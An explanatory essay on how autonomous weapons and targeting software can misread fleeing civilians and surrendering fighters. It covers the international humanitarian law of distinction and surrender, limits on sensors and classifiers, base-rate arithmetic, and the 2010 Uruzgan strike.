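# Deaths caused when autonomous weapons and targeting software misread civilians who run and people who surrender

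## Who may not be attacked, and what running or surrendering changes

Some weapons can select and strike a target on their own once a person has switched them on, and some software draws up lists of targets for soldiers to approve. Both depend on sensors, and much of what a sensor can record about a person is movement, such as how fast they are going, in which direction, and whether their arms are up. Under the law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, whether soldiers may attack a person depends on who that person is and what they are doing in the war. Movement is a poor guide to either. Diplomats wrote these rules for human soldiers, who themselves find them hard to apply.

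In a hypothetical case, soldiers on a rooftop watch people scatter seconds after a shell lands on a street in a contested town. A shopkeeper runs for the corner. An enemy fighter runs the same way to rejoin his unit two streets back, while another drops his rifle and puts his hands up. The soldiers may not shoot the shopkeeper. They may shoot the running fighter, even while his back is turned. They may not shoot the fighter with his hands up, although he was a lawful target half a minute earlier.

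### Weapons that choose and software that proposes

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) promotes and interprets this body of law. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, after a person activates it, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. Many states share this definition. The system strikes when sensor readings match a target profile, a stored set of features such as the shape, heat or speed of a type of military vehicle. The user therefore does not choose the particular person or object that triggers the strike, and probably will not know in advance which it will be.

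The usual definition of an autonomous weapon doesn't require artificial intelligence, so even a landmine qualifies. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, think this definition is too broad for most purposes, and point out that a literal reading of "select and engage" would cover a propaganda chatbot that chooses whom to message. Narrower definitions also have problems. Britain's defence ministry used to reserve the term for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", and could then say that it had none. The broad definition is more useful here because a weapon too simple to meet a narrower one does the same harm to the person it kills.

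The Geneva expert group in which states debate these weapons agreed on similar wording for lethal systems in 2026. According to a United Nations transcript from September 2026, the group understood that a weapon meets the definition if its users give it only a class of targets and the system works out which objects belong to that class. It distinguished this from giving the weapon a specific group of targets that personnel have picked out themselves, such as a particular formation. So a drone sent to strike any armed man in a valley would seem to be autonomous, while one sent against a platoon that an officer has already found may not be. States agreed in November 2026 to start drafting an international instrument, as reported in The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026), so the wording could still gain legal force.

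A decision support system is software that proposes or ranks targets for a person, who then decides whether to strike. The ICRC analyses such software separately from weapons, as an aid to human decisions.

After a killing, it matters what role the machine played. If it chose the target, no person judged this victim before the strike. If it flagged the target, someone had the chance to disagree and did not. If it only supplied the picture, as a drone's camera does for its pilot, a person misread the victim, whatever the quality of the image.

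### Who counts as a civilian

The central duty, called distinction, is to direct attacks only at fighters and military objects. The main treaty text is Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions and covers wars between states.

Soldiers of a state at war are lawful targets at almost any time. Buchan (2018), in *The Rule of Surrender in International Humanitarian Law*, explains that they are legally presumed to be taking part in the fighting constantly, so an enemy may attack them even when they threaten nobody at that moment. The rules are less clear in civil wars, where members of an armed group who have a lasting combat role can be targeted in the same way, and some lawyers would extend this to every member of the group's military wing, whatever their job. Lawyers still disagree about whether soldiers must capture a fighter when they easily could.

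Everyone else is a civilian. Because this definition is purely negative, civilians have no characteristic appearance. Someone watching from a distance can identify a civilian only by looking for signs that the person is a fighter and finding none.

Under Article 50 of the Protocol, a person counts as a civilian in case of doubt, but the article does not specify how much doubt is enough. The ICRC's formula is that the attacker must assess, in the particular situation, whether there are sufficient indicators to warrant an attack. In a 2019 policy note for the British disarmament group Article 36, Maya Brehm lists the evidence needed to lift the presumption among the questions that lawyers have not resolved. By her own strict standard, detecting a firearm would not be enough to make its holder a valid target, even together with data on his clothing, gestures, height and location. Even someone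 who rejects this campaigner's reading can accept that running speed leaves much more doubt about a person's status than a rifle does.

Civilians lose their protection from attack only "for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia understood this to cover acts of war likely, by their nature or purpose, to cause actual harm to the enemy's personnel or equipment. Intent can decide whether a civilian stays protected, even when a camera would record the same actions either way. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. He remains protected if he means to sell them for his own profit, but if he is taking them to help the other side, he is a lawful target for as long as the theft lasts.

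On Buchan's account, direct participation includes preparing for the hostile act, carrying it out and its immediate aftermath. A civilian who fires at a patrol and sprints away is therefore still a lawful target for the first part of his sprint. At some point he becomes a protected civilian again, but the rule does not specify when. The United States does not accept that people who fight repeatedly regain protection between attacks, an idea it calls a "revolving door". The ICRC considered and rejected the American position, which Buchan describes as controversial.

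### Out of the fight

Fighters are also protected from attack once they are *hors de combat* (French for "out of the fight"). Under Article 41, this applies to a fighter who is in the enemy's power, who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, or who is unconscious or so badly wounded or sick that he cannot defend himself.

The article bars attack on anyone whom the attacker recognises as being in this condition, or who "in the circumstances, should be recognized" to be in it. An attacker cannot escape the rule by failing to look, but he does not break it by shooting a man whose surrender no reasonable soldier could have seen. With machines, the question is whether "should" refers to what the sensor was able to register or to what a competent person would have noticed in its place. If it referred only to the sensor, attackers using cruder weapons would have a lighter duty, which can hardly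 be the purpose of the rule.

The protection lasts only while the person commits no hostile act and does not try to escape. The official commentary's examples of hostile acts include resuming the fight, destroying equipment and trying to communicate with one's own side.

### The same run, with opposite legal meanings

A fighter who runs away remains a fighter and may still be attacked, a rule that seems settled. In the Gulf War of 1991, American forces drew criticism for attacking Iraqi troops who were plainly retreating near the Kuwaiti border. Buchan recounts that the Defense Department told Congress a retreating force remains dangerous. Its example was the march out of the Chosin Reservoir in Korea in 1950, when outnumbered American and British troops turned their retreat into a battle and defeated two Chinese armies. The ICRC takes the same view of the law. Units train to fire on a retreating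 enemy to discourage a counterattack, and the law does not forbid it.

A civilian who runs away remains a civilian. Running away is not a hostile act, and it does not oblige him to stop, wave or explain himself.

So whether a running person may lawfully be killed depends on his status, which he had before he started to run. Vehicles raise the same difficulty. The ICRC warns that a weapon meant for utility trucks carrying enemy soldiers could easily strike similarly shaped trucks full of fleeing civilians. Running may be evidence of who somebody is, strong in some places and weak in others, but it does not itself make him a target.

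A captured fighter is the only person in this part of the law whose status changes simply because he runs. His running is an attempt to escape, and under the proviso in Article 41 that makes him a lawful target again.

### Surrender changes a person's status

A fighter who is a lawful target becomes a protected person when he raises his hands to surrender. Buchan traces this rule to the ideas that there is no military need to kill someone who has stopped fighting and that doing so is an affront to human dignity. The sudden change in status is a problem for autonomous weapons because, on the ICRC's reading, the user must judge the lawfulness of every possible strike when activating the weapon, and a fighter may surrender after that.

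Buchan's reasoning implies that civilians cannot surrender, in the legal sense, unless they are taking a direct part in the fighting, because otherwise they have nothing to give up. A shopkeeper who keeps running with his hands at his sides has therefore not failed to surrender, and a soldier may not treat this as grounds for attacking him.

With fighters the burden runs the other way. The man who wants to surrender has to make that plain, and his enemy generally has no duty to offer him the chance first, however hopeless his position. (Aircrew who parachute from a stricken aircraft are an exception: once on enemy ground they must get an opportunity to surrender, unless they are clearly engaging in a hostile act.) Treaties and military manuals give little detail on what a valid surrender consists of, so Buchan worked from state practice and proposed a test of three questions:

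1. Has the person done something that clearly shows he no longer intends to fight?
2. Would a reasonable soldier, in those circumstances, have noticed?
3. Has the person submitted unconditionally to his captor's authority?

In many national military manuals, laying down weapons and raising the hands meets the first test for surrender. But a soldier caught by surprise may raise his arms in surrender while still carrying a weapon, and a system that sorts people by whether they are armed could miss this. The ICRC adds that laying a weapon down to surrender and preparing to shoulder it may look similar to a sensor.

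Most of the difficulty lies in deciding what a reasonable soldier would have noticed. In 1991 American tanks with plough blades broke through Iraqi lines and filled in the trenches, burying soldiers who had sought to surrender. The United States argued in its official report that an offer to surrender must come when the other side can receive it and act on it. Buchan accepts that an attacker moving fast at night may miss one. He expects more of a commander who has his enemy pinned down and could check through binoculars or night-vision goggles before firing.

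Military logs from the Iraq war that began in 2003, which WikiLeaks published in 2010, describe a harder case. The crew of an American Apache helicopter reported that two insurgents had got out of a truck wanting to surrender. A military lawyer advised that they could not surrender to an aircraft and remained valid targets, and the crew killed them both. People made every judgement, and the machine at most supplied the images. The crew had recognised the surrender, but the lawyer dismissed it on a ground that the scholar Adam Roberts called dogmatic and wrong. Buchan agrees with Roberts that an offer of surrender binds the enemy once it reaches him, wherever he is.

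After raising their hands, surrendering fighters must still follow the captor's reasonable orders, such as to kneel or keep still. Buchan treats refusal as a hostile act that ends their protection. During the 1982 Falklands war, the head of the British army's legal service took the view that troops still under fire from other Argentine positions could stay where they were and require the men surrendering to come forward. An order that would expose those men to crossfire would not be reasonable.

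### White flags, false surrenders and quarter

States disagree about whether a white flag means surrender. Buchan found that the manuals of Belgium, Cameroon, France and the Dominican Republic treat it as a sign of surrender. For the United States it signals a wish to negotiate, so under the two countries' manuals an American unit could take a Belgian soldier's surrender for a request to talk. Canada and Côte d'Ivoire also deny that the flag necessarily means surrender. According to the British manual, it has no legal meaning beyond a wish to communicate, but in practice it has come to indicate surrender when individual soldiers or small parties show it.

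At Goose Green, in the Falklands, some Argentine soldiers raised a white flag, and a British lieutenant and two soldiers went forward to accept what they took for a surrender. Enemy fire killed all three. Apparently one group of Argentines was trying to surrender and another was not. Buchan concludes that the white flag is not a legally recognised sign of surrender, and he wants states to clarify its meaning. His conclusion seems right as a reading of state practice, but a soldier would still be reckless to fire on a white flag because his manual described it as ambiguous.

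If the men at Goose Green who raised the flag were also the ones who fired, they arguably committed perfidy. Article 37 forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by inviting him to trust in a legal protection and then betraying that trust. Examples include pretending to surrender, to be wounded or to be a civilian. False surrenders also endanger people who later surrender sincerely. Ordinary trickery remains lawful, including decoys, camouflage and mock operations. A feigned retreat is presumably lawful too, since it doesn't invite the enemy to trust in a legal protection.

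Article 40 protects the possibility of surrender by banning attackers from *denying quarter*, which means ordering that there be no survivors, threatening the enemy with this, or fighting on that basis. The ICRC argues that weapons which select human targets but cannot recognise a clear surrender or a helpless enemy may breach this rule, depending on how an army uses them, and especially if it sends them out in swarms. The ICRC is right to qualify this claim, because a machine's failure to recognise a single surrender is not a policy of leaving no survivors. But an army that releases hundreds of such weapons, knowing that they cannot spare anyone, comes close to having such a policy.

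In policing, by contrast, human rights law allows force only where it is necessary and proportionate, generally after a warning, so running away does not by itself justify killing someone.

For the people in the street, and some others who might be there with them, the wartime rules come out as follows.

| Behaviour | Legal status | What an observer can see |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian runs from the blast | Attack unlawful | Someone running |
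| Civilian runs just after firing at soldiers | Attack lawful in the immediate aftermath | Someone running, and the shot if the observer was already watching |
| Fighter retreats | Attack lawful | Someone running, perhaps with a weapon or uniform |
| Prisoner runs from his captors | Attack lawful again | Someone running |
| Fighter raises his hands to surrender | Attack unlawful if a reasonable soldier would notice | Raised hands, possibly a weapon |
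| Fighter waves a white flag | States disagree | A white cloth |
| Fighter lies unconscious | Attack unlawful | A still body, or a man taking cover |
| Fighter fakes surrender in order to kill | Attack lawful; the killing is perfidy | Raised hands, until he fires |

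## How sensors and software turn a person's movement into a target

A drone high over a contested town first records a shopkeeper, a retreating fighter and a man with his hands up as small clusters of coloured pixels. Getting from those pixels to a strike can take seven steps. A sensor records the scene, a detector finds the people in it, a tracker follows them from frame to frame, and a classifier labels what they are doing. The system may then add other data, such as phone records, and compare the result with a target profile. The last step is the strike. Simple weapons skip most of these steps and explode in response to a heat reading, while a decision support system stops before the strike and passes a name or location to a person. Each step passes on less information than it received, so later steps can rarely recover what an earlier one lost.

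### What a pixel covers

Suppose a video frame 1,920 pixels wide covers 50 metres of street. Each pixel then covers about 2.6 centimetres, and a forearm 10 centimetres wide spans about four pixels. If the drone climbs until the frame covers 200 metres, each pixel covers about 10.4 centimetres and the forearm is less than one pixel wide.

A rifle is roughly 90 centimetres long and 5 thick. In the tighter frame it appears as a line about 35 pixels long and two thick. An arm beside it is shorter and twice as thick, so software has some basis for telling them apart. In the wider frame the rifle is nine pixels long and half a pixel thick, and its colour blends with whatever lies behind it. A raised arm and a raised rifle both appear as faint lines on a body 17 pixels tall. Movement makes this worse. A hand swinging at five metres per second travels 5 centimetres during an exposure of a hundredth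 of a second, which smears it across two pixels even in the tighter frame, and video compression then removes more detail.

A longer lens puts more pixels on a distant person but shows less of the area around him. Zooming in on a shopkeeper who is running from a shell burst cuts the burst out of the picture, so the image no longer shows why he is running.

Raised arms look shorter when a camera views them from a steep angle. If the camera looks down at an angle θ below the horizontal, the apparent length of anything upright is multiplied by cos θ. In the tighter frame, sixty centimetres of raised arm span 23 pixels from the side, about 12 at 60 degrees and four at 80. From directly overhead, raised arms merge into the head and shoulders. Turning sideways can also hide an arm. *Conceptual Design of Human-Drone Communication in Collaborative Environments* (2020) describes software that recognised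 one arm signal, meaning "no", from a drone 2 to 5 metres up and only 3 metres away. Recognition became erratic once the camera was more than 65 degrees off the frontal view.

Thermal cameras record heat instead of reflected light, which makes people easy to find at night, but they usually have fewer pixels than visible-light cameras. At a common width of 640 pixels, each pixel covers 7.8 centimetres in the 50-metre frame, not much less than the width of a forearm. Thermal cameras don't record colour, so a white cloth may not stand out. A rifle at the same temperature as its surroundings can also blend into them. Other warm objects show up as well as people, and a sensor can confuse the two. *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields*, a Popular Science article about a report from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, gives the example of an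 infrared sensor that mistakes several clustered radiators for people.

Ordinary smoke blocks a normal camera. A thermal camera works through some kinds of smoke, but armies also make smoke that blocks heat radiation. When someone runs out of a cloud of smoke, the camera has no record of what he was doing ten seconds earlier. The ICRC holds that to use a weapon lawfully, users must understand how darkness, weather and enemy countermeasures affect its sensors.

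### Finding people and keeping hold of them

A detector draws a box around each thing it registers as a person and gives the box a confidence score. Engineers set a cut-off, and the system drops any box that scores below it. A low cut-off lets through boxes around trees and shadows. In October 2020, according to Popular Science, an executive of a military sensor company demonstrated an algorithm that he said could tell military vehicles from civilian ones, and in his video it marked a tree and a person walking through a car park as identical targets. A high cut-off drops real people, which is a less obvious danger because every later estimate of who is standing near the target will leave out any civilian the detector missed.

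Software has difficulty detecting people who are small and distant in an image. Angelidis, Psiris and colleagues (2026), in *The Gap Is in the Geometry*, pooled results from 67 works, many of them on video from drones and satellites. They looked for cases where researchers had tested the same method under easier and harder conditions of height, angle, object size or duration. Accuracy fell under the harder conditions in 315 of 318 such evaluations. On one dataset of road traffic, detectors kept a median of 27 per cent of their low-altitude score when the footage was shot from high up, and 37 per cent of their side-view score when it was shot from a bird's-eye view. Those figures are for vehicles, and detection is probably worse for people, since all 40 detectors in a 2019 contest on still images from drones did less well on pedestrians than on cars.

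Angelidis and colleagues concede that benchmark papers set out to expose weaknesses, so the sample may lean towards hard conditions. They also found a dataset filmed over the sea in which the highest flights were the easiest, though in that dataset the camera angle and mix of objects also changed with height. Even so, a count of 315 out of 318 leaves little doubt about the direction.

The tracker matches each person in a frame to the same person in the last one by comparing positions and appearance, and gives matching boxes the same number. When two people cross, the numbers can swap. Ahmad, Pina and colleagues (2026) describe this problem in *ATRACT*, which covers their work on a drone system to help medics find wounded soldiers. Their volunteers' numbers changed whenever people overlapped or left the picture and came back, so the team had to repair the sequences by re-ordering the boxes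 and matching them by position and path. In a scattering crowd, a swap could move the label "armed" from a fighter to a shopkeeper who ran past him, and every later step would treat the shopkeeper's movements as the fighter's.

Swaps and losses become more likely the longer a tracker runs. In the pooled results, 41 trackers kept a median of 34 per cent of their short-clip score on long sequences. Cutting the video from 30 frames a second to 10 lowered scores much less, leaving 89 per cent.

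### Naming the action

A classifier typically takes a short sequence of cropped images of one person and scores every action on a fixed list. Most designs then convert the scores into shares that add up to one, by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. This formula cannot return "none of these" unless the designers add a category for it. If the list consists of running, crawling and limping, and a man is dropping to his knees to surrender, the three shares still add up to one, and the largest may be close to one.

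Researchers began testing how well software recognizes human actions in drone video with Okutama-Action (2017), a dataset in which people switch between actions and do several at once. *Heatmap Pooling Network for Action Recognition from RGB Videos* (2025) describes a much broader dataset, UAV-Human, which has 22,476 clips of 119 people performing 155 actions in 45 settings, by day and by night. Smaller datasets are still in use, including Drone-Action, which has 240 clips of 13 common outdoor actions, according to *Beyond the Horizon* (2025).

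In *UAV-OVO*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the UAV-Human dataset to isolate the effect of camera angle. They trained models on videos shot at up to 30 degrees below the horizontal and left out those between 30 and 40. They then tested the models on 3,100 new videos from the shallow range and 3,100 from above 40 degrees, with the same number of clips of each action in both sets. The existing model that coped best with the change identified the action in 66 per cent of the shallow clips and 34 per cent of the steep ones. Another model scored 68 per cent on the shallow clips and 25 per cent on the steep ones. A correction method that the team designed for this problem recovered less than two percentage points.

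An accuracy of 34 per cent is well above random guessing, which would score under 1 per cent among 155 actions, and a weapon would have far fewer actions to tell apart. Nearly a third of the steep-angle clips also came from a different drone in new locations, which may explain some of the drop. But a model that learned actions from the side and loses half its accuracy from above is poorly suited to an aircraft that may dive at its target.

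General vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in words, seem much more accurate at first. In *UAVBench and UAVIT-1M*, Zhan and Yuan (2026) gave still frames from drone videos to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash without training it for the task. It correctly named the action in 97.5 per cent of frames from MOD20, which has 20 actions, and the event in 84.9 per cent of frames from ERA, which has 25 kinds of event.

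The categories explain a good deal of this. They include windsurfing, figure skating, kayaking, harvesting and traffic collisions, which can be recognised from things like the sea, the ice or a wrecked car. The list also includes "running", "fighting" and "conflict", but not surrender. On a street under fire, the background doesn't help distinguish a fighter from a shopkeeper.

Questions that go beyond the visible action are harder. *MM-UAVBench* (2025) tests models with multiple-choice questions about drone images. On its questions about intent, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o each scored 50 per cent, while people scored 89 per cent and guessing would score 25 per cent. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 2025, and current models probably do better, but the gap matters because a civilian's protection can depend on what he means to do.

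| Test | Task | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| UAV-Human videos, shallow camera angle | 155 actions | 66% |
| UAV-Human and added videos, steep angle | 155 actions | 34% |
| MOD20 stills | 20 actions, mostly sport and outdoor life | 97.5% |
| ERA stills | 25 kinds of event | 84.9% |
| Intent questions on drone images | Multiple choice | 50% (people 89%) |
| Acted battlefield injuries, video only | 6 actions | 71% |
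| Acted battlefield injuries, video and body sensors | 6 actions | 86% |

### Staged footage and unfamiliar places

The last two rows come from the medics' project, *ATRACT*. Its footage resembles war more closely than the others' does, but still not very closely. Healthy cadets wearing chest sensors acted out an arm injury, a head injury, limping, and walking and then collapsing. They also crawled and ran uninjured. Real casualties' readings are hard to get and raise ethical problems, so the team used a model trained on intensive-care patients' records to alter the cadets' recorded heart and breathing rates. The test set was so small that the accuracy figures appear to be multiples of one-seventh.

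The team's classifier correctly identified limping, collapsing, running and crawling but mistook the arm injury for a collapse. A larger model recognised the arm injury but mistook the head injury for an arm injury. The researchers mapped which pixels had influenced the result and found that their classifier's output for "head injury" depended heavily on a hand raised to the head. An actor shows a head wound this way, but someone with a real one may lie still or stagger, and a man with his hand near his head may be doing something else, such as starting to surrender.

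Footage of real panic is scarce for similar reasons. Researchers can't ethically endanger people to film how they flee, and volunteers told to run know that they're safe. They run upright, in ordinary clothes, on clear ground, and don't carry children, double back for someone or freeze. A model trained on them has no examples of such behaviour and will classify it as whichever listed action it most resembles. Armies do hold real combat video, and some of it must show people fleeing and surrendering, but it is not publicly known whether anyone has labelled it for training.

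*Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021) offers a more hopeful view. It proposed software that would recognise protected symbols and basic signs of surrender in order to prevent attacks, and rated these problems as ranging from "easy to difficult, but not impossible". In its demonstration, a standard detector found the markings on the tents and trucks of a mobile military hospital. This is one of the easier problems, because a red cross has the same shape on every tent and does not move.

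Even with the right training examples, accuracy drops when the system moves to a new place. *A Deployment Study of Identity-Gated Drone Gesture Control* (Salih, Chaabeni and Aït Oufroukh, 2026) tested a classifier on seven hand signals from a single operator, who stood less than a metre from the drone in the flight tests. The classifier scored 99.7 per cent when the training and test images came from the same recording session, but averaged 91 per cent on sessions it had not trained on. Through the drone's video link, it scored 78 per cent on the ground and, in a separate test, 85 per cent in the air. One version trained in a cluttered room scored 47 per cent in front of a plain wall.

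The first figure was high because neighbouring video frames are almost identical, so the classifier was tested on images very similar to those it had trained on. The in-flight average also obscured poor results for one signal. The classifier recognised "back" in only a third of the frames and labelled most of the rest "left" or "right". A frightened stranger 150 metres away is more likely to be misread than a cooperative man making a simple hand signal at arm's length.

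Extra training helps mainly with material like the training set. Zhan and Yuan trained a small vision-language model on a large collection of drone images, including some from the ERA dataset. Its score on ERA rose from 60 to 93 per cent, while its score on MOD20, which was not in the collection, rose only from 83 to 86. The model had less room to improve on MOD20, but two other models in the same experiment also gained much more on ERA. An army that tunes its software on one city should therefore expect lower accuracy in the next.

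### Other data and the target profile

Systems that look for particular people combine video with other data. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain* follows an invented case involving kinds of software that the group says advanced militaries already use. A phone enters a watched area, and registration records link it to Christo, a 30-year-old man. Based on his contacts, calls, posts and trips past a base, a program rates his likelihood of belonging to the enemy army at seven out of ten, which meets the threshold. A drone then films four people loading trucks, and its software labels them "military-aged males" based on their size and gait.

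Adding data can also introduce errors. A phone record shows where a handset is, so the software gives the owner's score to whoever is carrying it. Separate clues may also have the same cause. A man who lives near a base will drive past it, know soldiers and get calls from them. If each of those facts alone would double the odds that he is a fighter, a program that treats them as independent multiplies the odds by eight. But all three may follow from his address, in which case together they justify little more than doubling the odds.

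The system then compares what it has detected with the target profile. Profiles work well for some targets. Kayser and Pletsch (2023), in *Increasing complexity*, written for the Dutch peace organisation PAX, note that ship-defence guns such as Phalanx and Goalkeeper have drawn fewer objections, partly because they have a simple profile, an incoming projectile. Few civilian objects fly at a warship the way a missile does. A profile for a person might require adult size, a long object in the hands and movement faster than a walk, and a shopkeeper running with a broom could match all three.

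Matching also discards the classifier's uncertainty. If the threshold for "long object is a rifle" is 0.70 and the classifier returns 0.71, the next step receives only a match. The ICRC lists four things on which the result depends: whether the profile describes a lawful target, how accurately the sensor reads, how well the software and other triggering parts work, and where the munition lands. If each were right 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain would be right about 81 per cent of the time (0.95⁴). Real errors are not independent, because smoke or a steep angle degrades detection, tracking and classification together. A chain that works well on a clear day can therefore fail at every step at once.

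### The last six seconds

A drone flying at 25 metres per second takes six seconds to reach a man 150 metres away, which is long enough for him to drop his rifle and raise his hands.

Whether a weapon can respond to a surrender depends on what its software is still computing. If the system stops re-checking the target after locking on, only the tracker is running. The tracker takes in the last image of the target and the new frame and outputs a position, so there is no output that could change from "target" to "protected". Engineers also build trackers to tolerate changes of pose, because a tracker would be useless if it lost people whenever they moved their arms. When a man raises his hands, he looks slightly different to the tracker, which updates its stored image and keeps following him.

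Locking on early also means deciding on the worst picture. If the frame covers 50 metres at a distance of 150, the view tightens as the drone closes in:

| Distance | Time left | Width of frame | Forearm spans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 m | 6 seconds | 50 m | 4 pixels |
| 75 m | 3 seconds | 25 m | 8 pixels |
| 25 m | 1 second | 8 m | 23 pixels |

The image that would settle whether he is holding a rifle arrives when there is almost no time to use it.

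Frequent re-checking is technically possible. The gesture system that Salih and colleagues flew handled about 22 frames a second and typically took 19 milliseconds from camera to command, on an ordinary laptop processor. An attacking drone would travel less than half a metre in that time, and six seconds would give more than 130 chances to detect a change. But such small classifiers recognise only the few actions on their lists, and the general models that might cope with something unforeseen are slower. NAVER Cloud's Drone AI Team, in *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control* (2026), let ten of these general models fly drones and found that the most capable responded so slowly that they lost moving targets.

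Re-checking the target cannot cover the whole approach. If the classifier needs one second of video to recognise an action and the drone needs another second to turn away, a drone flying at 25 metres per second cannot respond to anything a person does in the last 50 metres, including surrendering. Designers could shorten that distance with a slower approach or a munition that can abort later, but both would give an enemy who is still fighting more time to shoot the drone down.

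Locking on to a target that a person picked does not by itself make a drone an autonomous weapon under the ICRC's definition. If a man surrenders as such a drone approaches and it still kills him, a person chose the target, perhaps lawfully, but nothing checked that choice again.

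## Judging a person who runs

Even if a system correctly detects that a man is running, a soldier or an autonomous weapon still has to interpret that fact. Running doesn't make anyone a lawful target, so it matters only as evidence of who he is, and it is usually poor evidence.

### How much running proves

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 people in the contested town, or 5 per cent, are fighters. This is the base rate, the proportion of fighters before anyone has looked at how people behave. When a shell explodes, nearly everyone wants to get away, so say 80 per cent of the fighters and 70 per cent of the civilians run. That makes 40 fighters and 665 civilians. The chance that any one runner is a fighter is 40 in 705, or about 5.7 per cent, which is hardly more than the base rate.

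Running is a better clue in a quiet street where people have noticed a drone overhead. Fighters have more to fear from the drone, so suppose 40 per cent of them run and only 10 per cent of civilians do. Among 50 fighters and 950 civilians, 20 fighters and 95 civilians would run. The chance that a runner is a fighter would be only about 17 per cent, even though fighters are four times as likely to run. A soldier who shot every runner would kill nearly five civilians for each fighter.

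These percentages are invented, because armies don't publish real ones. The arithmetic is Bayes' theorem, which is easiest to use with odds:

odds after seeing him run = odds before × (share of fighters who run ÷ share of civilians who run)

If 5 per cent of the people are fighters, the odds that a person is a fighter are 1 to 19 before he or she runs. Running multiplies those odds by 1.14 in the explosion case and by 4 in the drone case. The multiplier would have to be 19 for a runner to be 50 per cent likely to be a fighter, and 171 for 90 per cent. If 80 per cent of fighters ran, a multiplier of 171 would require fewer than one civilian in 200 to run, and more civilians than that run when they are near an explosion.

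The base rate matters more than the running does:

| Share of fighters in the area | Chance a runner is a fighter, after an explosion | Chance a runner is a fighter, quiet street |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.1% | 3.9% |
| 5% | 5.7% | 17% |
| 20% | 22% | 50% |
| 50% | 53% | 80% |

The bottom row might describe a front line that most civilians have left. A runner in a quiet street there is probably a fighter, but someone who stood still would already have a 40 per cent chance of being one.

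Software errors weaken the clue further. If the software labels 90 per cent of runners correctly but also labels 10 per cent of everyone else as running, the 17 per cent in the quiet street falls to 11 per cent.

A soldier could fairly say that he never judges a man by running alone, but also by where the man came from, where he is going and what he has in his hands. A man who sprints out of a house seconds after a shot came from its window is much more likely than his neighbours to have fired it. But nearly all of the evidence against him is that he left that house just after the shot, and he would be almost as suspicious if he walked. Adding "moving faster than a walk" to a target profile with two other conditions makes it barely stricter just after an explosion, because civilians nearby run too.

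### A mother running towards a soldier

Running can also look like an attack. *Losing Humanity*, a 2012 report by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, describes a hypothetical scene in which two children play with toy guns near a soldier and their frightened mother runs after them, shouting at them to stop. A soldier could understand her fear and the children's game, and hold his fire. An autonomous weapon might register only a person running towards it and two armed individuals.

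To read the scene correctly, a machine would need to infer several things that images of moving bodies don't settle. It would have to distinguish toys from rifles and children from adults, which is hard from overhead, where height barely shows. It would also have to determine that the woman is running to the children and not to the soldier. If she starts 40 metres away and the children are three metres to one side of him, the two paths differ in direction by only about 4 degrees. Her shouts would make her purpose clear to anyone who understood them, but a drone's rotors would probably drown them out. Finally, the machine would need to take into account that a parent may run towards an armed man because he is dangerous.

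In 2012 no software had that last piece of knowledge. Today's general vision-language models can describe why a parent would act this way, and with a close view and clear sound they would probably interpret the scene correctly. Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, in *Urgent Need for Treaty on Autonomous Weapon Systems*, still argues that autonomous weapons "would lack the ability to interpret complex situations". That now seems too sweeping as a prediction about all software, but it remains a reasonable description of a small classifier on an attack drone, with a fixed list of actions and a few seconds of video.

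Defenders of these weapons can argue that a robot doesn't have to shoot to save its own life, which is a better reply than improved recognition. The soldier in the story may be frightened too, and frightened soldiers shoot people. *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a teaching case by Rešlová on the ICRC's website, reprints a 2013 report in which the UN expert Christof Heyns described the argument that robots should have to match human conduct, "which is not always a very high standard". A robot's designers could make it wait until the woman reaches her children, at the risk of losing the machine. That works only if the army accepts the loss and has no soldiers beside the robot who need protecting, and in many real cases it does have soldiers there.

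### Uruzgan, 2010

On 21 February 2010, three vehicles carrying more than 30 civilians drove through Uruzgan province in Afghanistan, near an American special forces unit. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Transcripts of U.S. drone attack* (2011), American personnel tracked the convoy for more than four hours, trying to decide whether it was friend or foe. The personnel included a Predator drone crew in Nevada, video screeners in Florida, the crew of an AC-130 gunship and the unit on the ground. Aircraft then attacked the convoy, killing up to 23 people and injuring 12.

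The official findings, *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (U.S. Forces Afghanistan, 2010), attribute the strike to the ground commander's belief that the vehicles held insurgents who were going round the side of his position to reinforce others in the area. Accounts of the incident generally describe the vehicles as heading away from his men by the time of the strike. The published findings don't state their direction, but the investigators concluded that he didn't clearly understand which way the vehicles were heading, where they were, who was in them or what they were likely to do.

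A flanking force moves sideways or even away from its enemy for part of the journey, so almost any route can fit the theory that a group is flanking. Civilians who want to avoid a battle also go around it. If insurgents and families are about equally likely to take a detour, then watching a group take one, even for four hours, doesn't change the odds that they are insurgents.

The crew treated missing evidence in a similar way, so the lack of a visible rifle could count against the passengers, just as a visible one would have. *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, a reconstruction on the blog Geographical Imaginations, recounts that the drone's sensor operator pointed the infrared camera at passengers in the back of a pick-up and remarked that it was odd how they all had a cold spot on the chest. The pilot answered that people had lately been wrapping things up in their clothes to keep anyone from identifying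 what they carried.

Seeing a rifle and failing to see one can't both raise the probability that a man is a fighter. If seeing one raises it, failing to see one must lower it, because the possible results of looking have to average out to what the observer believed before he looked. The drop may be tiny if fighters nearly always hide their weapons. A cold spot might count as a separate clue, although a blanket or a fold of thick cloth could also produce one on a February morning in the mountains. The crew also first called the people "individuals", "passengers" and "guys", and later "military-age males", a term that fits most men in any Afghan village.

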